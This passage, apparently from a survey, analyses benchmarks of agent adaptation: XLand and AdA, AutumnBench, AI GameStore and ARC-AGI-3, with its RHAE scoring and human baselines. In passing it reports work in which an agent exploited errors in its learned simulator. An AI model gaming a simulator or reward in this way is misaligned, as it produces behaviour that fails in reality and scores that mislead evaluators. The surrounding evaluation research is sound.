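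The final agent scored at least one point on every test task that a human could solve. One point out of 900 is a low threshold, but the agent also averaged 585 points on 42 hand-made tasks, at least 65% of the best possible result. Those tasks included hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in training.

The generator could not have produced some of the hand-made tasks. Its worlds always had a way up to the higher floors, so the researchers placed the agent in a world without one. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may have been searching for a ramp, or that it may simply have learned to move objects around when nothing else worked. We can't tell which from a single episode, and the second explanation requires much less understanding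 on the agent's part.

XLand mostly offered one of the three kinds of newness, new tasks under known rules. Objects and gadgets always behaved the same way, and the agent was given its goal. To improve at a particular task, the agent needed further training that changed its network.

### An agent that learns between attempts

DeepMind's next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), had to discover rules and learn from its mistakes without further training. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They extended XLand with *production rules*, which turn objects into other objects. A rule might be that when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. The system can hide all or part of a rule from the player.

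To make a task, the generator picks a goal and then works backwards, adding a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It also adds irrelevant objects and dead-end rules that use up something the player needs. In a hand-made example called *Wrong Pair Disappears*, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it.

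AdA gets several attempts, or *trials*, at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial the world resets to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory. This memory is part of a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and records the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards. The network's trained parameters, or *weights*, stay fixed across trials, so the learning rule $L$ can change only what is in memory. Training therefore has to produce a network that uses its memory well.

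Training has this effect because the rules change from task to task. A fixed routine that works for one set of hidden rules will fail for another, so a network gets more total reward if it uses early trials to work out what to do in later ones. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*, because slow learning across many tasks produces a faster way of learning within each one.

AdA also chose tasks differently, keeping an archive of those with the highest estimated *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. Nobody knows the best possible score for most tasks, so the system estimated regret from signs such as errors in the agent's predictions. It trained the agent on archived tasks and regularly tried new ones, replacing the archived task with the lowest regret whenever a new one had higher regret. Only regret on the last trial counted, which favoured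 tasks that the agent had not mastered even after practice.

Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator. In *Wrong Pair Disappears*, AdA first tried different combinations of objects, then repeated the right one more quickly once it had found it. With eight trials, it did nearly as well as a version whose weights the researchers had trained further on the hand-made tasks.

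An agent trained on up to six trials kept improving up to 13 trials but no further, although training with more trials and a longer memory extended the range. AdA also did not plan its exploration around the number of trials available. Its first-trial score was almost identical whether it had one trial or eight, even though with eight it might make sense to spend the first one exploring. Bauer and colleagues note that this may be the best strategy for these tasks or a flaw in the training.

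### The comparison with people

The researchers recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-made tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and basic mechanics. Because people remember tasks they have already played, each player attempted a given task only once, in a single session of one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

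The median score rose with practice for both AdA and the players, and on most tasks AdA's score rose at least as steeply as the players' did. Players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also compared each group with its own best result. AdA could solve some tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required very precise control. The results are good evidence that AdA could improve within minutes, as people do, on tasks of this kind.

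This result is much weaker evidence that AdA learned as efficiently as people. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at normal speed even if each step was a single frame. Chollet's measure counts this training against AdA either as an enormous amount of experience, if we start from the untrained network, or as priors that already contain much of the skill, if we start from the trained one. The human players also had decades of experience handling objects, but none of it was in XLand.

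### The limits of a generator

People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In *Spacer Tool*, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Situations where one object is used to move another were extremely rare in training. AdA still failed after a human expert demonstrated the solution in the first trial, shown from AdA's own viewpoint. Demonstrations did help AdA on some other tasks, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that this one was too far from anything in its training.

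XLand's generator can produce at least $10^{40}$ different tasks, but they cover a limited range because they all combine a few ingredients. These include four shapes, three colours, a handful of relations such as "near" and "touching", and up to five rules. Every production rule has the same form, in which some objects disappear and others may appear. An agent that has learned this form has therefore learned much about tasks it has never seen.

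In one experiment, the researchers replaced the varied landscapes with a single empty room but kept the number of tasks the same by varying where objects started. In the empty room, performance stopped improving beyond a certain network size and then declined. With varied landscapes, it kept improving up to the largest network in the experiment. The two groups of agents were tested differently, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the variety of landscapes mattered, not just the number of tasks.

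Success on held-out tasks may therefore show that training covered the generator well, not that the agent can adapt to new kinds of rules. But AdA did adapt to an unknown rule from a familiar family. Four of the hand-made tasks looked identical at the start, with the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, but needed different actions, so no agent could tell from memorised answers which one it was in. On the simplest of the four, AdA tried objects until it found the rule that worked.

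The two results are compatible. XLand is a fair test of how quickly an agent can work out which of a large family of rules applies, but it shows little about how the agent would handle a rule outside that family. An autonomous agent will probably need both abilities. The first is useful in office software, for instance, where many unexpected problems take familiar forms, such as a missing file or a changed password.

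### More trajectories, more tasks and more worlds

Developers often say they are "scaling environments" when they are only producing more practice in the same environment. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can increase. One is the number of *trajectories*, which are records of single attempts at a task.

| What increases | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | The number or quality of attempts | Playing the same 500 Procgen levels for longer |
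| Tasks | Goals, constraints or starting conditions | New Procgen levels of one game, or new goals in the first XLand |
| Environments | Actions, dynamics, observations or feedback | New production rules in AdA's version of XLand |

Zhang and colleagues argue that only the third trains an agent to adapt when the rules change. They propose choosing the agent's way of acting $\pi$ and its learning rule $L$ together:

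$$\max_{\pi,\,L} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E} \sim p(\mathcal{E})}\big[J_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi, L; K)\big]$$

$J_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the agent's return in environment $\mathcal{E}$ after $K$ steps of adaptation, and $p(\mathcal{E})$ is the distribution of training environments. AdA's training is close to this formula, but measures adaptation in trials instead of steps. The formula averages over the environments in $p(\mathcal{E})$, so a high value doesn't guarantee good performance in an environment that $p(\mathcal{E})$ never produces. A wider distribution covers more environments, but the same limit applies to any it still leaves out.

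Zhang and colleagues support their case with argument rather than experiments, and they accept part of the opposing case. They grant that if a company uses an agent in software that rarely changes, training on more tasks in that software may bring most of the practical benefit. Another objection is that agents may learn quirks of artificial worlds that don't carry over to real ones. Zhang and colleagues reply that researchers can't study adaptation without repeated, controlled changes of rules, which real software seldom provides. That is a good reason to use generated worlds for research, but it doesn't show that skills learned there will transfer.

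The approach has since spread from games to the tools that language models use. Zhang and colleagues describe systems such as EnvScaler (2026), which writes programs that create new sets of tools with their own rules of use. They also describe AutoEnv, which generates environments with different rules to measure how well agents apply what they learn in one environment to another.

### Learned worlds and commercial games

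XLand's programmers wrote its rules in code, so they could check them, repeat them exactly and change one at a time. A newer approach trains a neural network to imitate how worlds behave. Given the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, the network predicts what happens next:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The subscript $\phi$ stands for what the network has learned, for example from video or recorded play. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) is a system of this kind that produces an interactive world from a written description. Jakob Bauer and Jack Parker-Holder, who had both worked on AdA, helped develop it. Such a system can offer far more variety than three colours and four shapes, without anyone having to program each world.

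Agents can also train inside a learned world, as Dreamer 4 (2025) does, according to Luo and colleagues. They also cite work from 2018 in which an agent could exploit errors in its learned simulator. Behaviour that depends on such an error will fail in the real game. Luo and colleagues find that researchers have not yet firmly established that learned worlds keep a persistent state, so that a door the player has opened is still open when the player returns. Without this consistency, an agent may reason correctly about a rule and still fail because the simulator breaks it.

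DeepMind's SIMA agents instead play games made for human players. The first version, from 2024, used a keyboard and mouse, without special access to the game's code. SIMA 2, which DeepMind described in a December 2025 paper, plays commercial titles such as *No Man's Sky*. Luo and colleagues class it among the agents that use one trained network across several games, unlike the Procgen agents. Zhang and colleagues list it with systems that developers train on many games and then test on unseen ones.

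Testing on an unseen commercial game avoids the limits of a single generator, since the game's designers had no reason to stay within what the agent was trained on. But commercial games share many conventions, such as health bars and crafting, and an agent built on a language model may have been trained on guides to a game it has never played. It is also hard to say whether a world generated by a network trained on a huge collection of video is new to an agent with similar training, because nobody can list everything the network has learned. XLand's designers, by contrast, could list every ingredient of their generator and build a task outside it, as they did with the world that had no way up to the higher floors. Some testers avoid generators, either by designing every game by hand, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3, or by rebuilding games that people already play.

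## AutumnBench and AI GameStore: testing what an agent learns from a new game

An agent can finish a game by happening on moves that work, and its score can be the same as if it had worked out the rules. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), including Chollet, object that most tests of generalization measure only how well an agent performs. They want to know whether the agent built a world model of the game, how much experience it needed, and how it revised the model when something contradicted it.

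They describe learning as revising beliefs at several levels. The lowest is a model $\Omega_1$ of one particular place or game, such as a mental map of New York. Above it are more general models $\Omega_2$, $\Omega_3$ and so on, such as everyday physics, which still apply when someone moves to another city. After observing $e$, a learner should believe in a set of models $\Omega$ in proportion to:

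$$P(\Omega \mid e) \;\propto\; P(e \mid \Omega_1)\, P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2) \cdots P(\Omega_n \mid \Omega_{n+1})$$

The first factor measures how well the specific model predicts what the learner saw. The others measure how plausible that model is given the learner's more general beliefs. Someone who has played one platform game expects gravity in the next, so they need fewer observations to learn it. A learner can also save effort by choosing actions whose results would differ under competing models, as a scientist does when designing an experiment.

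Ying, Collins and colleagues therefore call for *novel games*, which hide some of their rules or goals, or change them during play. The games should differ enough from well-known ones that published guides don't help, but ordinary people should be able to learn them. Testers need a growing supply of these games, because a game becomes less novel as systems practise it. They should also watch how players explore. In a 2021 experiment that the group describes, people concentrated on the parts of a game that were likely to reveal how it worked, while a standard reinforcement-learning agent wandered widely.

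The group concedes that an agent might adapt without a world model, by matching patterns across an enormous range of training data. That would satisfy a user who cared only about winning. But a tester can also ask questions that the agent didn't need to answer to win, and an agent that knows the rules should be able to answer them.

### Exploring first, answering later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built such a test. Their protocol, WorldTest, has three steps:

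1. The tester describes the kind of task that will follow, but not its details.
2. The agent explores an environment with no goal or reward. It can reset the environment whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The tester adds a goal, alters the environment or does both, and scores only what the agent does from then on.

The agent receives no reward during exploration, so it cannot just repeat actions that earned points. People and programs can take the same test because the score depends only on behaviour, whatever form their knowledge takes.

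AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 cells by 16. Some simulate plant growth or sandcastles, and others resemble Atari games or strategy games such as Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Players press arrow keys, click on cells or wait. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- **Predicting hidden frames.** The agent watches a recording of play with parts of the later frames covered, then chooses which of six pictures belongs in the gap at the end.
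- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer reset.
- **Detecting a changed rule.** The agent plays a version of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and has to identify the first frame that shows the change.

### A balloon that stops obeying

In one AutumnBench world, adding a grey block lowers a balloon. In a hypothetical version of the task, each new block from step 20 onwards raises the balloon instead.

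During exploration, a careful player adds a block and sees the balloon drop. It resets, waits a few steps without adding a block, and sees the balloon stay put. It then adds one block, and later a second, to check that each has the same effect. In the test, it keeps adding blocks until the balloon rises at step 20. It tries once more to make sure, reports a change and picks frame 20. A player that never connected the blocks with the balloon would have no reason to find that frame odd.

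If the change comes at step $t^*$, picking that frame or the one before scores 1, and picking any earlier frame scores 0. For a later frame $t$, the score is:

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - \frac{t}{t^*}\, e^{-t/t^*}} - 1.178$$

If the change happens at step 20, choosing frame 18 scores nothing, frame 30 scores 0.89 and frame 40 scores 0.71, so a false alarm loses far more points than a late answer. The player can also look back through the frames before choosing, so a player that notices the change late can still get full marks. The score therefore mostly reflects whether the player knew the old rule well enough to recognise the first violation, rather than how quickly it noticed the change.

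### People and models on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each task. They also tested five models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The models received each grid as text, with a scratchpad and a history of their moves, and had one attempt per task. People did better than every model in all 43 worlds and on all three kinds of task.

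That comparison favors people, though. Online volunteers vary in how hard they try, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each task to represent an engaged person. On a pass-or-fail task that only 5 of the 20 people solved, this composite player gets full marks, although a person picked at random would have had a 25% chance of solving it. The models' scores were not selected from repeated attempts in this way. The result is good evidence that some people could do what these models mostly could not, but it doesn't measure how far ahead a typical person was.

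The records of exploration are more useful. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to change one thing and keep the rest the same. On a 0-to-1 measure of this overlap, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. People's choices also became more focused as they explored. Waiting is harder to compare because the world advanced several times a second for people whether or not they acted, while the models had to choose to wait.

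Too few resets can't fully explain the low scores, because OpenAI's o3 failed to reset in only three environments and still did worse than people. Warrier and colleagues point to a second weakness in the models' written reasoning. When a test contradicted a rule a model had inferred earlier, the model sometimes noted the contradiction and then used the old rule anyway. According to the argument for novel games, a final score would hide this failure to revise. But the evidence comes from reading examples of reasoning, and nobody has shown that the failure caused the low scores.

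The researchers also ranked the models by cost per task and found that scores rose steadily with cost in 25 environments but not in the other 18. They take those 18 as a sign of limits that more computing won't fix. This evidence is weak because one unlucky attempt by one of the five models can break a steady rise.

### How AI GameStore rebuilds popular games

AutumnBench's worlds are small and made for research, whereas *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) starts from games that people choose to play. The researchers collected 7,500 games from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the online shop Steam, then kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Of these, 100 passed a check by Gemini 2.5 Flash that they would work as short browser games with a numerical score and no need for specialist knowledge,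 such as the rules of poker.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description, and automated tests caught bugs. Members of the research team then played the games and told the model what to fix, typically over four or five rounds. Each game took about half an hour to make. In a separate check, participants compared clips of the new games with clips of the originals and rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 on average, compared with 16.8 for clips of unrelated games.

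For the human baseline, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes apiece, which gives about ten players per game. Seven models played every game three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Since none could react in real time, the harness paused the game every second while the model chose its next moves. The researchers rescaled each score so that the median human result was 100:

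$$\text{normalized score} = \text{clip}\left(100 \times \frac{\text{raw score}}{\text{human median}},\; 1,\; 10{,}000\right)$$

Clipping raises values below 1 to 1 and lowers values above 10,000 to 10,000. Each model's overall score is the geometric mean of the clipped values across the 100 games. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 8.3 and Qwen3-VL-32B lowest at 4.7, but the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

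The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and often reached 10–30% of the human level on the others, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that a model usually gets 8% of a human score. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 1 on 35 games and 25 on the other 65 has a geometric mean of 8.1 but an ordinary average of 16.6. The geometric mean also depends on the minimum score the researchers chose. If they had set it at 0.1 and the model had scored 0.1 on those 35 games, its geometric mean would have been 3.6. The finding that models made almost no progress on about a third of the games is more robust than the overall score.

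Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. But few of the games required much working out of hidden rules. The average demand for it was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 5, so at most about a quarter of the games can have rated 2 or higher. The models also received a description of each game. AI GameStore therefore mainly measures how well a system plays a game after a short introduction, and much less how well it discovers what the game is.

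### Whether human games stand for general intelligence

Ying, Truong and colleagues define the Multiverse of Human Games as every game that people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it. They argue that people design games as practice for life, so a system that could learn all these games as well as a person can would have the abilities that human life requires.

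In Chollet's terms, using human games as the test is a choice of scope and weights. It has an advantage over Legg and Hutter's choice because at least some people can learn each human game, while most environments that a computer could simulate would seem pointless to people. The idea that games serve as practice is plausible for hide and seek but weaker for phone games, whose designers mainly want people to keep playing. Games also tend to have clear goals and quick feedback, which long projects often lack.

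The researchers accept that the 100 games are a narrow sample even of this space. Their filters removed games that take more than a few minutes or lack a numerical score. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of general intelligence, but a low score is more informative, since a system that can't pick up two-minute games as ordinary people do is not yet a general player of human games.

### What players already know

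Models can use what they have read to play familiar games. *Cards Against Contamination* (AlRashed, Wang and Orabona) notes that the best strategies for games like chess are widely available online, which makes it hard to tell memory from reasoning, and introduces a new card game to avoid this problem. AI GameStore keeps 90 of its games private, but models can still recognize the conventions of a popular genre. AutumnBench has a similar problem, since 14 of its worlds mirror known board games or puzzles.

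Familiarity evidently was not enough for the models that Ying, Truong and colleagues tested to score well. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than competing models, even though it played games written by a model from the same developer. The objection about familiarity will matter more if scores rise.

A player can use some prior knowledge without spoiling a test. People also bring years of gaming to a new game, and Ying, Collins and colleagues want to measure, in part, how players use general knowledge to learn faster. Knowing that platform games have gravity is different from remembering the solution to a particular level. One way to separate the two is to rename a game's pieces while keeping every rule. A player that relies on remembered guides should then do worse, while one that works out what each piece does should do almost as well as before. Changing a rule while keeping the names makes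 old knowledge misleading.

Skill at a game can depend heavily on recognising particular pieces. *AlphaDefect* (2026) trained a network to play the card game Slay the Spire 2, then continued the training with the identities of cards and other game objects removed from its input. That version won none of 1,000 games, while an unaltered one won 57.3%. Removing identities is harsher than renaming them, because it also makes different objects harder to tell apart, so the result doesn't show that the network would have failed to learn new names.

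Two students proposed new mechanics for 30 of AI GameStore's games. In one variant, a cat that used to patrol a single platform can chase the player's mouse through open space, but only sees what is in its line of sight. AI GameStore left these variants out of its evaluation. Comparing a model's performance on each variant and its original would help show whether the model had learned the rules of the game it was given or was relying on the rules it expected.

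Neither paper reports results for the models that later scored near 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The gaps between people and machines in both papers were measured on models from 2025, so they don't show how the newer models would perform.

### What a separate test can find

On AutumnBench, an agent that pressed keys at random reached the planning goal about 40% of the time when it had 1,000 steps, and every time in nine worlds. A tester who saw only those successes might think the agent understood the worlds. Testing it on hidden frames would show that it didn't, because it would pick the right frame only one time in six.

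Testing an agent on several tasks in the same world can also help show why it fails. An agent that predicts the balloon's movements but can't bring it to a target probably knows the rule but plans badly. One that fails at both may never have learned the rule, and its record of exploration may show that it never tried adding a block. A single score for finishing the game doesn't separate these explanations, even if it counts wasted moves, as ARC-AGI-3's RHAE does.

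AutumnBench doesn't test whether an agent can adapt to a change after detecting it. Its change-detection task ends when the agent picks a frame, so an agent can get full marks for spotting that the balloon now rises without having to fly it anywhere. An agent working alone that notices a tool behaving differently still has to find another way to finish the job.

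## ARC-AGI-3: how its games are built and scored

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 is a series of levels. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, then complete one level after another. ARC Prize's in-house studio made 135 of these games. An agent gets credit only for levels it completes, and its score compares the number of actions it took with the number people took on their first attempt.

### Playing ls20 for the first time

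In ls20, one of the public games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a list of the available actions. A game can offer at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and selecting a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, and nothing changes until the player acts. The game's name is a code because ARC Prize keeps its descriptive names private in case they contain hints.

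A sensible player tries each key and watches what changes. In ls20, this reveals an object that moves around a map. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the aim is to bring a matching symbol to another object, after the symbol has gone through various changes. The player therefore has to find out what changes the symbol and guess that the match matters, which they can confirm only by finishing the level. The player has three lives and can lose them through careless experiments.

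Other games are played mainly by selecting cells. ARC Prize shows people and agents whether they can select cells, but not which of the 4,096 cells will respond. In a 2025 trial, one agent made nearly 350 fruitless selections in the game vc33 before it learned where to click.

The first level of every game is a deliberately easy tutorial. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who finished the first level by luck will probably get stuck. Players can restart the current level at any time, but a restart counts as an action for an AI agent, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) notes.

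ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities. In ls20, trying the keys is *exploration*, and working out what changes the symbol is *modelling*. Recognising that the symbol has to match is *goal-setting*. Finding a route and correcting it after a surprise is *planning and execution*.

Every game has a fixed winning condition that the player has to infer, and ARC Prize tells models that their goal is to win. This is narrower than the goal-setting that *ARC-AGI-3* calls "a cornerstone of autonomy", which it describes as an agent picking its own targets, partly from an intrinsic drive. Inferring what a designer wanted is a useful skill for an agent with vague instructions, but it is no evidence that a system forms its own goals.

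### Keeping the games unfamiliar

The designers could rely only on Core Knowledge priors, including intuitive physics such as bouncing. They could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The games still have lives and levels, which are conventions from arcade games rather than Core Knowledge. Most adults know these conventions, but so does any model trained on text about games, so they probably don't favour people or models much.

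Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a practical check, ARC Prize compared the lengths of programs that solve the games. If $p_A$ solves game A, $p_B$ solves game B and $p_{AB}$ solves both, the games are probably too similar when:

$$|p_{AB}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p_A| + |p_B|\big)$$

This is a rough but usable stand-in for the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula, though the test is lenient. Suppose two games each take 500 lines to solve, and 400 of those lines are the same for both. One program could solve both games in about 600 lines, which is only 40% shorter than the 1,000 lines of two separate programs. The pair therefore passes even though the games share most of their logic.

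If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are already as short as possible, almost no pair can fail. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one, so it can reach the threshold only if all three programs are the same length. The test therefore detects little besides near-copies. It also compares the games only with one another, not with a model's training data, so their unfamiliarity depends mainly on the designers' judgement.

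The limit on random success is stricter. ARC Prize released a few games early, in 2025, and found that random search could beat some of them. StochasticGoose, which won the preview competition, learned which actions were likely to change the picture and tried those. It finished 18 levels but took about 256,000 actions.

For the full release, automated players took up to a million random actions in each game and were not supposed to beat any level after the tutorial. ARC Prize also mapped levels as graphs, with a node for each state and a link for each action, to estimate how often a random player would win. The limit was one win in 10,000 tries. The first level of ls20 has a rate of 1 in 355, which is 28 times the limit, but ARC Prize accepts some lucky wins on tutorial levels and gives those levels little weight in the score.

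ARC Prize divided the games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through their developers' servers, with a small risk of leaks |
| Fully private | 55 | Judging the prize competition |

ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, which should limit how much practice on the public set helps. ARC Prize keeps public-set results off its official leaderboard. To show how little these results can mean, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

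### How RHAE turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3's score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE), counts both the actions players use to find out how a game works and those they use to carry out a plan. It builds on a measure from robot navigation that gives credit for reaching the destination and more credit for taking a short path.

For each level $l$ that the agent finishes, let $a_l$ be the number of actions it took and $h_l$ the human baseline. The level score is:

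$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, because later levels require more understanding. If the agent finishes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

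The first term is a ceiling that prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

For example, a game might have five levels with human baselines of 10, 12, 20, 30 and 40 actions. An agent might finish the first three levels in 10, 24 and 40 actions, then fail the fourth.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Ratio | Ratio squared | Weighted score |
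|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | Unfinished | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | Not reached | – | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 15%, although it finished 60% of the levels. Without squaring, it would score 3.5 out of 15, or 23.3%. If each completed level earned full credit and the weights stayed the same, it would score 6 out of 15, or 40%.

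To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level, so ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, but the agent also loses the chance to score on later levels. In the example, an agent stopped on level 2 never reaches levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight. If it was slow to understand the game but would then have played well, the limit takes away most of the score it could have earned.

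### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid each participant about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants played about nine games each, with one attempt per game. They were prompted to stop a game after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

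ARC Prize accepted a candidate game only if at least two of about ten people finished every level. The designers revised or dropped the others. The claim that "Humans solve 100%" therefore partly reflects how ARC Prize chose the games. It means that at least two people could finish each game, but it doesn't show how many games a typical person could finish.

People finished the public games in 145 of the 342 attempts in ARC Prize's table, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the private completion rate is probably lower. ARC Prize also excluded low-effort sessions and attempts of 30 actions or fewer, which may have raised the public rate.

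A panel of ten is also small. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least two of the ten would finish it. With hundreds of candidate games, some that very few people can finish may have qualified by luck.

OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester's RHAE on the public set was 48%, based on the official records of play. It did not show its calculation, and it was arguing at the time that ARC Prize's setup understated the ability of OpenAI's models. Still, the estimate is plausible. In the public game ft09, four of ten people finished all six levels, while the others finished 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Because of the ceiling on game scores, those ten people could not have averaged more than 46%, however few actions they used.

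momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a critical forum post, made a rougher estimate of 40–80% from ARC Prize's graphs, with help from Claude. Average performance was also well below 100% on the previous test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved at most about 53% of its semi-private puzzles.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the launch that people and models were scored on different scales. The human 100% was the share of games that enough people had finished, whereas the models' scores of less than 1% measured efficiency. A fairer comparison would have put the models against the average tester's efficiency score, about 48% on the public games and less on the harder private ones. The gap would still be enormous, but the choice of human baseline matters more as models improve, because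 an AI system that scored 60% on the public set would already be ahead of the average tester.

### The changes of April 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions anyone had needed to finish it, and no level could score more than 100%. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the upper median action count among people who finished the level and raised the cap to 115%. With four or five finishers, the upper median is the third-lowest count.

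ARC Prize gave two reasons for replacing the old baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was shorter, so the baseline rewarded luck. A player could also beat the baseline easily on most levels but score below 100% because of one poor level.

For a hypothetical level that four people finish in 10, 12, 18 and 30 actions, the change raises the baseline from 12 to 18, so an agent that takes 24 actions scores 56% instead of 25%. ARC Prize puts the overall effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That makes sense for models that were scoring close to zero, but it seems small for people, whose action counts are much nearer the baseline. According to its changelog, ARC Prize also changed the versions of 15 of the 25 public games in the same update, so earlier and later results on the public set may not be comparable.

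The new baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it still doesn't represent the median person. For example, six people reached the last level of bp35, but only two finished it, and the baseline comes from the slower of those two. The baselines for later levels, which count most, therefore tend to come from the more capable players.

The April version of ARC Prize's paper contains some inconsistencies. One of its passages still gives the second-best human run as the baseline. More importantly, it prints the formula for the level score as:

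$$S_l = \left(\min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)\right)^2$$

This formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows a score of up to 132%, although the text gives 115% as the maximum. The text appears to be right. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, used the official scoring program and gives the formula with the cap applied after squaring. ARC Prize's scoring rules also set the maximum at 115%.

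The difference could affect a strong agent's score. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, and the baseline for the last level is 40 actions. With the cap at 115%, it can take up to 47 actions there and still score 100% for the game. With the printed formula, it could take up to 67.

Even under the correct formula, beating the baseline on some levels can make up for being slower on another. An AI that scores 100% must have finished every level, but it may have been slower than the baseline on some, so ARC Prize is slightly wrong to say that such an AI has matched or beaten the baseline on every level.

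The paper also calculates scores for games with five levels, although its design rules require at least six. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, an average of more than seven. The formula works for any number of levels, so the scores are correct, but the five-level examples overstate how much early progress counts in the actual games. The first three levels contribute at most 40% of the score in a five-level game, 29% in a six-level game and 11% in a ten-level game such as lf52.

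### Objections to the score

momom2 argues that squaring punishes anything below human performance for no good reason, so that the score comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches the best human. ARC Prize's defence is that an agent that needs twice as many actions as people would otherwise get half marks, which makes clumsy play look too similar to good play. The penalty also discourages brute-force search.

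momom2 is right that the score is most informative about agents near human level, although the comparison with the best human is wrong under the April rules, and an agent at half the human pace still gets 25%. An agent that finished every game using four times the baseline number of actions would score 6.25%, and so would one that matched the baseline in one game out of 16 and finished nothing in the others. The share of levels completed would distinguish the two, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether an agent can get a job done alone. Differences between scores near zero are even less informative. The Decoder gave 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and ARC Prize's April paper gave 0.50%, but neither figure shows much about how far the model got.

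Another complaint is that RHAE, like Chollet's formula, doesn't count computation, so an agent can consider thousands of plans between two key presses without penalty. ARC Prize calls this choice "opinionated" and argues that counting actions exposes brute-force attempts, gives people and machines a common unit, and partly reflects risk, since each action is another chance for something to go wrong. It also shows the cost of each run beside its score.

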